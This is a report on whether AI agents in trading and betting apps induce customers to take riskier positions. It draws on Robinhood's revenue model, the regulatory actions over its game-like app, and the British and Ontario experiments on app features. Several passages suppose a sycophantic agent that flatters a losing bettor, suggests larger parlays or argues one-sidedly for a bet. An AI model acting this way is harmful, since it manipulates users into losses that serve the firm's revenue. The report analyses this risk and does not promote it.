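# AI Agents in Trading and Betting Apps: Do They Push Customers Toward Riskier Choices?

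## How trading and betting apps earn money, and what a conversational agent adds

Brokerages, sports-betting companies and crypto exchanges have begun to put conversational agents into their apps. A customer can type a question about a share or a football match, and the agent answers in ordinary sentences. Some agents also suggest trades or bets, and some can place them. The firm gives the agent a persona (a name, tone and personality), which can be brisk and dry or warm and encouraging. Whether a warm persona leads customers to take more risk with their money depends partly on psychology and partly on business models, because most of these firms earn more when customers trade or bet more.

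### Where the money comes from

Stockbrokers used to charge a commission on each trade. In 1993, one large US broker charged $30 plus 1.7% of the trade's value, according to *Demystifying payment for order flow* (2021), by the US trading app Robinhood. Robinhood dropped commissions, and other brokers followed, but it still earns money from its customers' orders through payment for order flow. When a customer taps "buy", Robinhood passes the order to a market maker, a trading firm that stands ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The market maker fills the order, earns from the gap between the two prices (the bid-ask spread) and pays Robinhood a rebate. For shares, the rebate is a fixed percentage of the spread. It averaged $0.0023 a share in the last quarter of 2020, so an order for 100 shares at that rate brought in 23 cents.

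Each rebate is small, so the income depends on the number of trades. Fortune (2021) reported that these rebates supplied 81% of Robinhood's $522 million net revenue in the first quarter of 2021. The company has since added other sources of income, but transactions still brought in $867 million of its $1.424 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 61%, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026). Ordinary shares accounted for only $121 million of the transaction revenue. Options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price before a set date and can expire worthless, brought in $399 million. Event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated thing happens, brought in $173 million, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

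Brokers also earn interest on margin loans, which let customers buy more than their own cash would cover. Someone who puts in $1,000 and borrows another $1,000 loses 20% of their own money when the price falls 10%. Robinhood's *How we make money* warns that margin traders can lose more than they deposited.

Crypto exchanges charge fees on trades, so their income drops when customers lose interest. Robinhood's crypto revenue fell 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while trading volume across its app and its Bitstamp exchange fell 38%. Third-quarter revenue at Coinbase, a US exchange, fell roughly 35%, with fewer traders active in an unusually calm market (24/7 Wall St., *Coinbase Q3 2026*, 2026). Srinivasan (2026), in *Coinbase Q3 revenue drops 35% as derivatives, prediction markets gain ground*, reports that a shift toward derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price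 of something else) and prediction markets limited the fall. Together, these products made up a quarter of Coinbase's transaction revenue.

A sportsbook is a company that takes the other side of its customers' bets and keeps what they lose. Its hold is the share of all money staked that it expects to keep, though published figures give the share it actually kept. The industry's rule of thumb was 7%. Altruda (2025), in *2025 Was Not Kind To (Most) Sports Bettors*, added up the US state reports published by early October 2025 and found that sportsbooks had kept about 10%, or $9.5 billion of the $95.4 billion staked. Altruda attributes the higher figure to parlays, which combine several outcomes in one bet and pay only if all of them happen. In six states that publish separate figures for parlays, operators kept 18.63% of the money staked on them. Card Player's *Parlay Betting Boosting Sportsbook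 Revenue*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that parlays made up 27% of the money staked in Illinois, New Jersey and Colorado in the first ten months of 2024, and 56% of what operators earned.

A sportsbook gains directly when its customers lose, but a broker paid per order does not. Sports revenue in Flutter's UK and Ireland division fell almost 7% when a run of results favoured bettors in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Punter-friendly sports results hit revenues at Paddy Power owner Flutter* (2026). Robinhood collects its rebate whether the customer's trade makes or loses money. Both kinds of firm still want customers to bet or trade more, especially in the products with the widest margins.

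That incentive is limited because a customer who goes broke stops paying fees, and because some income arrives whether or not anyone trades. Robinhood had 4.2 million subscribers to Gold, its paid tier, at the end of 2025. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Feels Chill as Crypto Slump Cools Revenue* describes revenue from these subscriptions as less tied to daily market churn. At Coinbase, subscriptions and services supplied $570 million of the quarter's $1.22 billion in revenue.

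### What one more trade or bet costs

The customer's side of the business comes down to one sum:

**expected cost = amount traded or staked × cost rate × number of times**

The cost rate is the average share of each trade or stake that the customer loses to spreads and fees in trading, or to the hold in betting.

In a hypothetical example, a customer makes ten $1,000 share trades a month at a cost rate of 0.1%. The expected cost is $1,000 × 0.001 × 10 = $10 a month. If alerts and suggestions raise the count to forty trades, the cost rises to $40. If the customer stays at ten trades but moves into options with a cost rate of 2%, it rises to $200. In Robinhood's comparison with 1993, a $1,000 order back then cost $47 in commission, which gave customers a good reason to think twice. Cheaper trading saved them money on each order but also removed that reason to hesitate.

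In an invented betting example, a customer places twenty $10 bets a month on single matches, and the sportsbook keeps 5% of the money staked on average. The expected monthly cost is $10 × 0.05 × 20 = $10. Suppose the same customer switches to parlays of four unrelated outcomes, each with an even chance. A fair bet on one outcome would pay back $2 for every $1 staked, but this sportsbook pays $1.90. A winning parlay therefore pays 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9, or about $13.03 per dollar staked, but the customer wins only one time in sixteen. The average return is 13.03 ÷ 16, or about 81 cents per dollar, so the sportsbook now keeps 18.5%. The expected monthly cost rises from $10 to $37, even though the customer places the same number of bets and stakes the same amount. The sportsbook's margin compounds with each outcome, which is a large part of why it keeps a much higher share of the money staked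 on real parlays than on other bets.

The sum gives an average and doesn't measure how widely results vary around it. In the example, the chance of losing the whole stake on a given bet rises from one in two to fifteen in sixteen. For shares, the sum also leaves out changes in price, which are the reason most people buy them.

### Measuring the extra risk

People take risks in these apps because they want to, and an app that offers options will have customers who lose money on them. This report focuses on induced risk-taking, which is the extra risk a customer takes because of the product's design, compared with what the same customer would take with a neutral design. Nobody can observe the same person using both designs at the same moment, so experimenters randomly assign people to one design or the other and compare the average risk each group takes.

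Adding an agent and making it warm can each affect trading, and the two effects call for different remedies, so a study's baseline matters. Comparing a warm agent with no agent measures the effect of adding one, and customers may trade more simply because asking in a chat window is easier than searching through menus. To isolate the effect of warmth, a study has to compare the warm agent with a plain-spoken one that offers the same products, prices and facts.

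Four things are worth measuring separately: how often people act, how much they commit each time, how risky the product is, and whether they continue after losses. A researcher who counted only the number of bets in Illinois, for example, would have reported a large fall in gambling, even though the amount staked fell only slightly. In July 2025 the state began to charge sportsbooks a fee on every bet, which some of them passed on to customers. In January 2026, the number of bets was 19.9% lower than a year before, but the money staked was only 2.8% lower (Altruda, 2026, *Illinois Sportsbooks Continue To Report Wagering Declines*). At the betting company DraftKings, customers placed 29.3% fewer parlays, but the average parlay stake rose 56% to $28.35, so the total staked on parlays rose by a tenth.

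Frequency, amount and product correspond roughly to the three terms of the cost formula. Continuing after losses has no term of its own because it depends on the order of bets or trades. For example, two customers might each place thirty bets in a month at the same stakes, but one bets once an evening while the other places all thirty in a single night, trying to win back the first loss. Their monthly totals would be identical, so to detect loss chasing, which means betting or trading more to recover losses, a researcher needs each customer's record in chronological order.

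A rise on any of these measures is not automatically harmful. Suppose, using invented returns, that a 30-year-old keeps $20,000 in a savings account paying 2% a year. After thirty years it would grow to about $36,000. In a share fund averaging 5%, it would grow to about $86,000, though with some bad years and no guarantee of that result. An agent that persuaded this saver to choose the fund would have induced risk-taking and probably helped them. CFA Institute's *Fun and Games* (2022), a study of game-like investing apps by an association of investment professionals, says that younger people can and should take investment risks. It adds that people who have lived through a market crisis tend to avoid shares afterwards, and that early losses may make new investors too cautious. An app that pushes beginners into options could therefore expose them to too much risk now and, if they lose money,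 lead them to take too little later in life.

An over-cautious saver can expect to earn more by taking more risk, but the average return on a bet is negative for ordinary customers, so the case for betting more has to rest on enjoyment. Some investors also trade for enjoyment. In CFA Institute's survey, nearly 20% of retail investors gave entertainment or speculation as their main reason for using a trading account.

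### What an agent adds to the app

Firms used design to shape customers' behaviour well before they had agents. Gamification is the use of game features, such as points, prizes, leaderboards and celebratory animations, in products that are not games. Securities regulators use a broader term, digital engagement practice, for any app feature meant to hold attention or prompt action, including notifications. Neither term implies wrongdoing. CFA Institute points out that gamification can teach people and draw them into investing, but it objects when firms direct nudges toward whatever earns them the most without telling customers so in plain language. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices against their own interests or intentions.

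An agent can respond to each customer's hopes, grievances and half-formed plans, whereas a leaderboard is the same for everyone. This makes sycophancy possible, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. If a customer who is $300 down writes that the next match feels like a certain winner, an agent without this tendency would give the odds and perhaps mention the $300. A sycophantic agent would praise the customer's instinct and offer to add a second match to the bet.

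How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. Some agents only answer questions. Robinhood's Cortex, which FX News Group's *Robinhood closes out strong 2025 with record Q4 Revenues of $1.28 billion* describes as an AI-powered investing assistant, roughly fits this group. The customer still has to choose a trade, decide its size and place it, and can stop at any of those steps. Other agents make suggestions, such as FanDuel's chatbot AceAI, which builds bets for the customer to accept or refuse.

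Some agents can also place trades. PYMNTS's *Investors Can Now Trade Directly Inside AI Chatbots* describes Co-Invest, which the company Liquid launched inside ChatGPT and Claude in May 2026. Users can fund an account, study more than 500 markets and trade without leaving the conversation, but they must confirm each order with a tap. Robinhood Agents, software that trades on a customer's instructions, lets customers choose whether trades need their approval. If a customer switches approval off, the agent may make many trades after that single decision to trust it.

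The boundary between answering questions and making suggestions is not always clear. Customers will sooner or later ask an agent built only to answer questions, "Should I buy this?", and an enthusiastic answer is hard to tell from a suggestion.

### From incentive to riskier action

The suspected mechanism begins when a firm that earns from activity chooses a persona and a training target that keep customers active. The training target is whatever developers reward when they tune the model, such as customer ratings, conversation length or the number of orders. Customers would come to trust the agent, feel that the trades or bets it proposes are less risky, and so take more risk. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. If people give higher ratings to agents that agree with them, training for ratings will produce sycophancy even if the team didn't seek it.

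| Link | What would have to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to persona and training target | Firms let their interest in activity shape the design | Company accounts; the actions against Robinhood over its earlier app; the agents and prediction models that Robinhood, FanDuel and DraftKings have built |
| Persona to trust | Customers trust a warm or human-like agent more than a plain one | Experiments with human-like financial advisers and with language models given different personalities |
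| Trust to lower perceived risk | The same trade seems safer when a trusted agent proposes it | The same experiments, where they asked about risk as well as trust |
| Lower perceived risk to riskier action | People then trade or bet more often, in larger amounts or in riskier products | Experiments that record choices; two regulators' trials of trading-app features, which test the step from design to action but without an agent |

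Very little of this evidence comes from customers using a deployed agent with their own money, so the case for the whole chain has to combine findings from different settings. The first link determines whether the chain leads toward risk, because trust alone doesn't; a customer who trusts an agent might let it talk them out of a fourth parlay. The basis of that trust also matters. Cognitive trust, which is based on judged competence, should weaken after a run of bad suggestions, but affective trust, which is based on feeling cared for, could survive a losing streak, when a customer most needs to doubt the next suggestion.

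Induced risk-taking can occur without factual error or fraud, though it is easily confused with both. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned firms in its 2026 oversight report about hallucinations, which PYMNTS summarises as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. An invented share price can cost a customer money even if the agent delivers it in a flat tone. But an agent that cheerfully lists three accurate reasons why a parlay might win, and never mentions the hold, has neither said anything false nor defrauded the customer. A firm that checked each of its agent's statements for accuracy would catch the invented share price but miss the one-sided case for the parlay.

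## Robinhood's game-like app and the actions brought against it

On 16 December 2020, Massachusetts accused Robinhood of using its app's design to get inexperienced customers to trade. The app had no conversational agent at the time, so the case concerns lists, notifications and animations. It is still relevant to AI agents because the state accused a firm that earned money on every order of inducing people to take risks, and had to work out which parts of a design a regulator can object to, and under what law.

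### What Massachusetts objected to

According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint*, Robinhood's median customer was 31, and 68% of the Massachusetts customers it had approved for options trading had little or no investment experience. When a customer made a trade, confetti rained down the screen. Robinhood offered new customers a free share and mentioned Microsoft, Visa and Apple in its promotions, although the chance of getting one of those was low. Existing customers could earn up to $500 a year in free shares by recruiting others.

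The home screen showed new customers a list of stocks popular on Robinhood, and another section had thirty more lists, including "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers". Notifications directed customers to these lists. Customers who had not yet traded might receive a notification saying that choosing stocks is hard and suggesting they start with those whose prices were changing the most.

Robinhood also used a game-like feature outside trading. In October 2019, it announced a cash-management service and gave everyone on the waiting list a numbered place. Customers moved up by tapping a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day, and those who skipped a day moved down.

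The Division argued that these features brought customers back to the app, that customers who came back more often traded more, and that market makers paid Robinhood for their orders. As evidence, it counted at least 670 customers with limited or no experience who averaged five or more trades a day. The most active of them had no experience and had made 12,748 trades since 1 February 2020, about 92 a day.

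Those startling figures describe only 670 customers, or roughly one in 700 of Robinhood's 486,598 Massachusetts accounts. The Division gave no figures for Robinhood's typical customer or for inexperienced customers at other brokers. Someone who trades 92 times a day might well trade as often in an app without features like confetti.

The state's account of the confetti also changed. In 2020 the Massachusetts Securities Division alleged that it fell after every trade, but the Division's *Consent Order*, which settled the case in January 2024, mentions it only for a customer's first trade. The difference matters for the theory of harm because confetti after every trade would reward repeated trading. If it fell only after the first trade, it might have made a beginner feel that buying a share was an achievement, but it couldn't have rewarded later trades.

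### The fight over the fiduciary rule

The lists mattered most to the legal argument. In March 2020, Massachusetts adopted a rule that holds brokers to a fiduciary duty when they give investment advice or recommend a trade. They must act with care and loyalty, and advise without regard to anyone's interests except the customer's. The state began enforcing the rule on 1 September 2020, and the case against Robinhood was the first under it, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Galvin Charges Robinhood Over Gamification and Options Trading* (2020). Most of the conduct in the complaint took place before enforcement began, since the Division's account went back to December 2017.

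The rule does not apply to brokers that make no recommendations, and Robinhood maintained that it made none because its customers chose their own trades. SIFMA (2021), a securities industry trade association, supported Robinhood in a court brief, arguing that the rule does not cover self-directed trading without recommendations or advice. The Massachusetts Securities Division had compared the app's use of lists to a human broker handing a customer a list of shares, feigning surprise when the customer buys from it, and then denying having recommended anything.

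ThinkAdvisor's *Galvin Appeals Robinhood Ruling That Struck Down State's Fiduciary Rule* (2023) recounts that Robinhood sued in April 2021 to overturn the rule. On 30 March 2022, Judge Michael Ricciuti of the Superior Court struck the rule down, finding that William Galvin, the Secretary of the Commonwealth and the state's top securities regulator, had exceeded his authority. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Galvin could still pursue claims that Robinhood had behaved unethically or dishonestly and had failed to supervise its employees.

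Galvin appealed, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court restored the rule on 25 August in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (2023). The justices held that state law gave Galvin broad power to define unethical conduct in the securities business. Robinhood had also argued that the rule conflicted with Regulation Best Interest, a federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. The justices ruled that the federal regulation sets a minimum that states may exceed.

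In this decision, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court addressed the rule and expressly left aside the dispute over what Robinhood had done. Later proceedings were to decide, as a question of fact, whether Robinhood's lists and notifications amounted to recommendations, meaning calls to trade or to adopt a strategy. Robinhood offered to settle less than five months later, so the question was never decided.

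### What the settlement changed

Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million, about 31 hours of revenue at the rate it was earning in early 2021. Only part of the sum was for the app's design, because the Massachusetts Securities Division's order also settled an investigation into a November 2021 data breach that exposed names, email addresses or phone numbers of about 117,000 people in the state. Robinhood admitted the facts of the breach but neither admitted nor denied those about its app.

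The order rests on a requirement that brokers observe "high standards of commercial honor" and on the duty to supervise, rather than on the newer fiduciary rule that the two sides had fought over for more than two years. The Division's complaint about the design had also narrowed. In 2020 it accused Robinhood of manipulating customers, whereas the order faults the company for introducing these features without procedures to supervise them properly.

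Robinhood had dropped most of the features well before it settled:

| Feature | When Robinhood dropped it | What it agreed to for Massachusetts customers |
|---|---|---|
| Confetti | By 31 March 2021 | No confetti or other celebratory imagery tied directly to how often people trade |
| A digital "scratch-off" ticket that revealed a customer's free share | By 5 April 2021 | No similar features that mimic games of chance |
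| Notifications that promoted particular lists | By January 2022 | No general notifications of this kind |
| Tapping game for the waiting list | After the complaint, on an unstated date | No similar game |
| Lists of popular shares | Kept | A label explaining that the list reflects Robinhood's data and not the whole market |
| Emojis | Not stated | None at any stage of a transaction |

The December 2020 complaint mentions the free shares but not the scratch-off ticket. The Division amended the complaint in October 2021, and the settlement resolves the amended version.

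The lists, which were the main support for the argument about recommendations, remained in the app with a label. A label may correct customers who think "100 Most Popular" ranks the whole market, but it does nothing to stop customers from buying a share because it is on the list, which helps to keep it there.

A Robinhood spokesperson told InvestmentNews that the company still rejected the premise that any part of its app, past or present, was "gamified" (*Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, 2024).

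Most of the terms ban specific design features, so compliance is easy to check, but newer features can fall outside them. A chatbot could warmly tell a customer in plain text that a tenth trade of the day shows real confidence. That message would contain no confetti or emoji, and a sentence of praise is probably not "celebratory imagery". A broader term required an independent consultant to review whether Robinhood's lists, interfaces and digital engagement practices complied with securities law when it used them with inexperienced customers. That review could in principle cover a chatbot conversation, but the order called for a single report within 90 days, before Robinhood had an assistant.

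### What the federal cases were about

Robinhood paid far more in cases that had little to do with game-like features. On 17 December 2020, one day after Massachusetts filed its complaint, the company agreed to pay $65 million to settle charges by the SEC (2020). The SEC found that Robinhood had misled customers between 2015 and late 2018 about its largest source of revenue, payment for order flow. It also found that Robinhood had failed in its duty to seek the best reasonably available terms for customers' orders.

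The SEC objected to what Robinhood told customers and how it handled their orders. It did not accuse the company of encouraging them to trade too much. The case is still relevant to incentives, because customers who don't know that a broker earns money on each order have less reason to be wary when its app suggests another order.

FINRA's first large case against Robinhood was more closely related to the app's design. *Robinhood will pay $70 million penalty for lapses, misleading customers* (Massa and Bain, 2021) reported the settlement on 30 June 2021. It included a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, which FINRA called the largest financial penalty it had ever ordered. Part of the case concerned false or misleading information, including about how much cash customers had and whether they could trade with borrowed money. Some customers saw inaccurate negative balances.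 One of them, who had turned borrowing off, died by suicide in June 2020 and left a note expressing confusion about how he could have borrowed money. A neutral-looking app could have displayed the same inaccurate information just as easily as a playful one. Another part of the case concerned outages, including one on 2 and 3 March 2020 that shut customers out of their accounts in a volatile market.

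The parts of these actions that concern options are the most relevant to risk-taking. Robinhood relied on software it called "option account approval bots" to decide who could trade options, with little oversight from its managers. FINRA found that the bots often approved customers based on inconsistent or illogical information. The Massachusetts Securities Division later cited approvals of customers under 21 who claimed more than three years of options experience, and of customers who reapplied minutes after Robinhood had rejected them.

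An approval check is a form of friction, a deliberate delay, limit or extra step before a risky action. When it fails, customers can move from shares into options, a riskier product, without anyone persuading them to. A study that looked only for persuasive features would miss this increase in risk. This failure is also the part of Robinhood's record that most resembles the problem of an AI agent, because the firm used software to assess individual customers and failed to check how it made those assessments.

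In a second case, on 7 March 2025, FINRA fined two Robinhood companies $26 million and ordered $3.75 million in restitution for customers who lost money through a practice called collaring. Robinhood converted some orders to buy or sell at the market price into orders with a price limit, and explained this inaccurately or incompletely. Some of those orders were cancelled, and customers who entered them again got a worse price. The rest of the case dealt mainly with money-laundering controls, an overloaded system for clearing trades, and trading reports. FINRA also objected to one form of persuasion, paid promotion on social media. Robinhood had failed to supervise the influencers it paid, and some of their posts made misleading promises.

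The SEC had brought another case that January, and two Robinhood companies paid $45 million. According to NYU's enforcement records, that case covered trading data, short selling, identity theft, recordkeeping and reports of suspicious activity. None of these federal cases produced a finding that confetti, lists or notifications had caused anyone to trade more.

### Did the app change how people traded?

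*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang, Odean and colleagues, 2022) examines Robinhood customers' trading using data from May 2018 to August 2020. The data came from Robintrack, a website that recorded how many Robinhood customers held each share. The researchers looked for shares that suddenly gained many new holders and followed their prices afterwards. They also compared Robinhood customers' purchases with those of retail investors in general.

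Robinhood customers crowded into fewer shares than retail investors in general. Their ten most heavily bought shares made up 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors overall. The shares they bought most intensely each day returned 4.7% less on average than a comparable benchmark over the next 20 trading days.

Customers underperformed the benchmark when many of them rushed to buy the same share at once, but their portfolios as a whole looked better. Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, used the same kind of data and found that a portfolio built from customers' combined holdings performed well between mid-2018 and mid-2020. Many customers held shares in large, familiar companies, and as a group they bought more during the crash of March 2020, shortly before prices recovered.

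Robinhood's defenders can accept all of this and still deny that the app was responsible, since its customers might have bought the same shares through any broker. A free app with no minimum balance that is advertised to young people will attract customers who already want to buy whatever is in the news. About half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, and the median account held around $240.

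Barber and colleagues accepted that Robinhood's inexperienced customers could explain part of the pattern, but argued that the app's features also explained part of it. In one test, they found that during Robinhood outages, retail trading fell most in the shares that were attracting the most attention. This is good evidence that Robinhood's customers were behind much of that trading. It doesn't show why they traded those shares, because an outage removes both the customers and the app's design from the market at once.

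The Top Movers list offered a better test of whether the app influenced what customers bought. It ranked shares by the size of their price change in either direction, and Robinhood's customers bought heavily into both the day's biggest winners and its biggest losers. This pattern closely matches the list, and a simple preference for winners wouldn't produce it. A preference for volatile shares would, however, and a critic would expect Robinhood's customers to have had that preference before they used the app. The study makes it likely that the list led to some of the buying, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

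The data also limit what the study can show about induced risk-taking, because Robintrack counted the holders of each share. Its data show which shares became popular, but not how often a given person traded, how much they staked or whether they carried on after a loss. The Massachusetts complaint was mostly about how often people traded, so the study supports the state's concern about lists much better than its claims about confetti or the tapping game.

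Removing those features did not provide a clean test either. Robinhood withdrew the confetti from the whole app in the spring of 2021, soon after a surge in trading that January, so a fall in trading might only have meant that the excitement had passed. The 2024 settlement applied to one state, which would normally allow a comparison with neighbouring states, but Robinhood had already removed most of the features everywhere. Random assignment avoids these problems, and two regulators have since used it in mock trading apps. Robinhood could have run the same test at any time by showing the confetti to a random half of its customers.

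## Two regulators' experiments with trading-app features

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Canada's Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) have built mock trading apps and randomly assigned people to versions with or without a particular feature. Neither app had a conversational agent, so the findings are about app design.

### The British experiment

*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the FCA with 9,140 people in the UK, about half of whom already used a trading app. Each person received 10,000 "experimental pounds", worth 50p in real money, and kept any gains. They divided the money among nine investments. Three were about as volatile as a stock market index, three were as volatile as a large technology company's shares, and three were as volatile as a cryptoasset.

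The market then ran for five minutes, with each minute representing a year. All nine investments had the same expected growth of 4% a minute, so the riskier ones fluctuated more without returning more on average. After the initial allocation, each trade cost 2% of its value. The best strategy was therefore to invest everything at the start and leave it alone. Participants could also switch to another screen and earn a penny for each short code they copied out, so they gave up these earnings while they were trading.

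A control group used the plain app, and each of the other four groups used a version with one added feature:

- **Flashing prices:** Prices flickered red or green, with arrows, as they moved.
- **Push notifications:** A message popped up every 15 seconds, even on the copying screen. It might report that a company had made gains and ask whether it was time to buy or sell. The messages covered only medium- and high-risk shares.
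- **Leaderboard:** Participants saw how their returns compared with those of traders from an earlier pilot.
- **Points and prize draw:** The app congratulated participants on winning 1,000 points after their first allocation, then gave them a 70% chance of another 1,000 each time they bought. More points meant a better chance of winning £10, a prize worth an average of 0.1p per person.

| Feature | Trades per person (control: 13.6) | Share of trades in the riskiest investments (control: 36%) | Share of final holdings in the riskiest investments (control: 30%) | Codes copied (control: 15.1) |
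|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing prices | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | 1.1 fewer |
| Push notifications | 1.5 more (11%) | 3.5 points higher | No significant change | 3.8 fewer |
| Leaderboard | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | 2.2 fewer |
| Points and prize draw | 1.6 more (12%) | 2 points higher | No significant change | 3.1 fewer |

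The main outcomes were the number of trades and the final holdings. The researchers held these to a stricter test of significance because they were comparing four features with one control group. They did not apply that test to the share of trades in risky investments. The result for notifications on that measure would have passed the stricter test, but the result for points would not have.

All four features drew people away from the paid copying task. Participants who received notifications gave up almost 4p in earnings, a noticeable sum next to a 50p stake. None of the features increased how often people looked up past performance and risk scores, and flashing prices reduced it by about 10%.

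No group earned significantly worse returns than the control group. Each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, but random price movements made individual results vary far too much to detect such a small difference in a five-minute game.

### Why more trades did not mean a riskier portfolio

Trading frequency and portfolio risk can move independently. A participant who put everything into a crypto-like share at the start and kept it would hardly trade but would hold a very risky portfolio. Another who bought the same share in the second minute and sold it in the fourth would make two high-risk trades and pay two fees, but finish with none of the share. Gathergood and colleagues think something like the second case happened with notifications and points, as people both bought and sold risky shares more often.

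The measure of final risk was the proportion of a participant's shares at the end that were in the three riskiest investments. It therefore left out any risk that people took on and dropped earlier. It also excluded cash, so someone with one crypto-like share and the rest of the stake uninvested would count as holding only the riskiest products. This matters for the leaderboard group, which left about 23% of its stake uninvested at the end, compared with 26% in the control group, and so had more money exposed to the market even though its mix of investments was not significantly riskier.

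The effects also differed by age. Among participants aged 18 to 34, notifications, the leaderboard and points each led to a riskier final portfolio. The published coefficients imply that each raised the share of holdings in the riskiest investments by roughly four to five percentage points. Among those aged 35 and over, the same features had almost no effect on risk or slightly reduced it. Flashing prices did not significantly raise risk in the younger group, but their effect differed significantly between the two age groups.

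Age made less difference to the number of trades. Points raised trading by similar amounts in both age groups, and only flashing prices had an effect that differed significantly by age. Gender and financial literacy mattered more. Notifications and points increased women's trading more than men's, while flashing prices and the leaderboard had a larger effect on people with low financial literacy.

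The age result on portfolio risk needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers compared all four features with the same control group, in which younger people happened to hold less risky portfolios than older people. If that difference arose by chance, every feature would appear to push younger people toward risk. The gap between the age groups was almost the same for all four features, which have little in common, and this makes chance a more plausible explanation. The researchers also tested six personal characteristics against both main outcomes, so some differences could have appeared by chance.

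### Ontario's points and popular stocks

The OSC's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with 2,430 Canadians, just over half of whom held investments. Participants traded $10,000 of play money in six fictitious stocks over seven simulated weeks. The prices came from real, very small technology companies. Participants earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance.

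One group received 100 points for every purchase or sale, and 1,200 points were worth one cent. The control group made 18.4 trades on average, and the points raised this by 39%, to about 25.6.

The effect in Ontario was more than three times as large as in Britain. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that fees may explain the difference, because Ontario participants could collect points by trading for free, while British participants lost 2% of the value of each trade. The experiments differed in other ways, including the British prize draw and copying task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fees.

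Another Ontario group saw a weekly list of three stocks labelled as the most actively traded. The list didn't change how often people traded, but it shifted their trading toward the listed stocks, which made up 50% of the value they bought and sold, compared with 44% in the control group. The OSC's 14% figure is the relative increase between these two shares, and it came from an exploratory analysis.

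The Ontario experiment measured how evenly people spread their money among six stocks, and neither feature changed that. The OSC had deliberately chosen stocks with similar risk, so the experiment could not show whether either feature led people into riskier products.

In 2024, the OSC's *Gamification Revisited* reported a second experiment, which tested four more features on 3,509 people. Three of these promoted the same stocks in different ways. Copy trading, which showed the exact trades of a "high performing" user, increased the share of trading in promoted stocks by 18% compared with the control group. A social feed with posts from fictitious users increased it by 12%. A plain table showing how many people had bought and sold each stock had no effect. None of the three significantly changed the number of trades.

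The OSC attributes this ranking to mental effort. Copy trading showed participants what to buy and how much to spend, whereas they had to work out for themselves what the numbers in the table meant. This explanation is plausible, but credibility could also account for the ranking, since the trader to copy was shown with a record of success and the people posting in the feed were not.

The fourth feature was a leaderboard that ranked participants by weekly return. The OSC expected it to increase trading, but people who saw it made 14% fewer trades. Those near the top or bottom traded less than those in the middle, perhaps because the leaders wanted to protect their position and those at the bottom had given up.

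Firms can also use leaderboards and similar features to reduce risk if they reward different behaviour. Mondo Visione's *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes* describes a third experiment, published in 2026, with more than 4,000 people. The OSC used a leaderboard, badges, goals and a live score to reward participants for spreading their money across eight stocks. Each feature increased diversification by a modest 3.5% to 4.5%.

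### What real customers' behaviour adds

The FCA has also studied people who use real apps. *Gaming trading* (2022) surveyed more than 3,000 customers of trading apps. The apps included one, from a more traditional investment platform, that had none of the features that concerned the regulator. Researchers estimated each person's appetite for risk from a hypothetical investment decision, then compared it with what the person had actually bought.

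On two apps that had these features and sold crypto, almost half of the customers surveyed had invested in products potentially beyond their risk appetite. The proportion was much lower on apps without crypto, though still higher than on the traditional platform's app. Customers of apps with more of the features traded more often and were more likely to report gambling-like behaviour.

The FCA warns that these correlations don't show whether the design caused the behaviour. As at Robinhood, the apps may have attracted people who already wanted to speculate. Whatever its design, an app that sells crypto also gives cautious customers a way to exceed their risk appetite that an app without crypto doesn't.

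Trading records raise the same problem. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025) found that the median user of an app with at least five such features made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with one or none. Users of the feature-heavy apps also earned lower returns, but nearly all of the shortfall came from crypto and contracts for difference, which let customers speculate on an asset's price without owning it. In the sample, these products were sold only by the feature-heavy apps, whose design may have steered customers toward them. The records can't separate that influence from the customers' own preferences.

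It is also unclear how common the features are now. The FCA reviewed 12 trading-app firms and found few of the features in use and none operating in a way likely to cause harm, although some apps switched notifications on by default. Wealth Professional's *OSC asks* reports that Ontario's regulator found that notifications, rewards, lists of trending assets and in-app games were common on the platforms it examined.

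### The limits of play money

Participants in these experiments could not lose their savings. The OSC found that its participants did not show the usual tendency to sell winning investments and hold on to losing ones, and suggested that they were less afraid of losses than real investors. Small stakes also make small rewards look bigger. The £10 prize in Britain was twenty times the stake, and Ontario's points were worth up to about 8 cents, compared with a maximum trading bonus of $1.70. Similar rewards might matter much less to someone with thousands of pounds in an account.

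Other differences could make the experiments understate the effects. Real apps can combine several features and repeat them for months, while the British experiment tested each one alone for five minutes. Neither regulator measured loss chasing, which may take days to develop. The experiments are better evidence that certain features can change behaviour than of the size of the change in a real account.

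The evidence from outside the laboratory is strongest for notifications. Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 doctoral dissertation by Moss, which found that notifications about price moves of 5% or more increased retail trading on Robinhood by 25% immediately afterwards. They also cite Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam's analysis of a large broker's records, which found that notifications led customers to trade with more leverage, meaning more exposure for each pound of their own money.

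### Which features could appear in a conversation

An agent can message a customer unprompted, as a push notification does. The British notifications arrived every 15 seconds, mentioned only riskier shares and asked about buying or selling. The experiment can't show which of these features increased trading, so its 11% increase can't be used to predict the effect of an agent that sends one message a week about an index fund.

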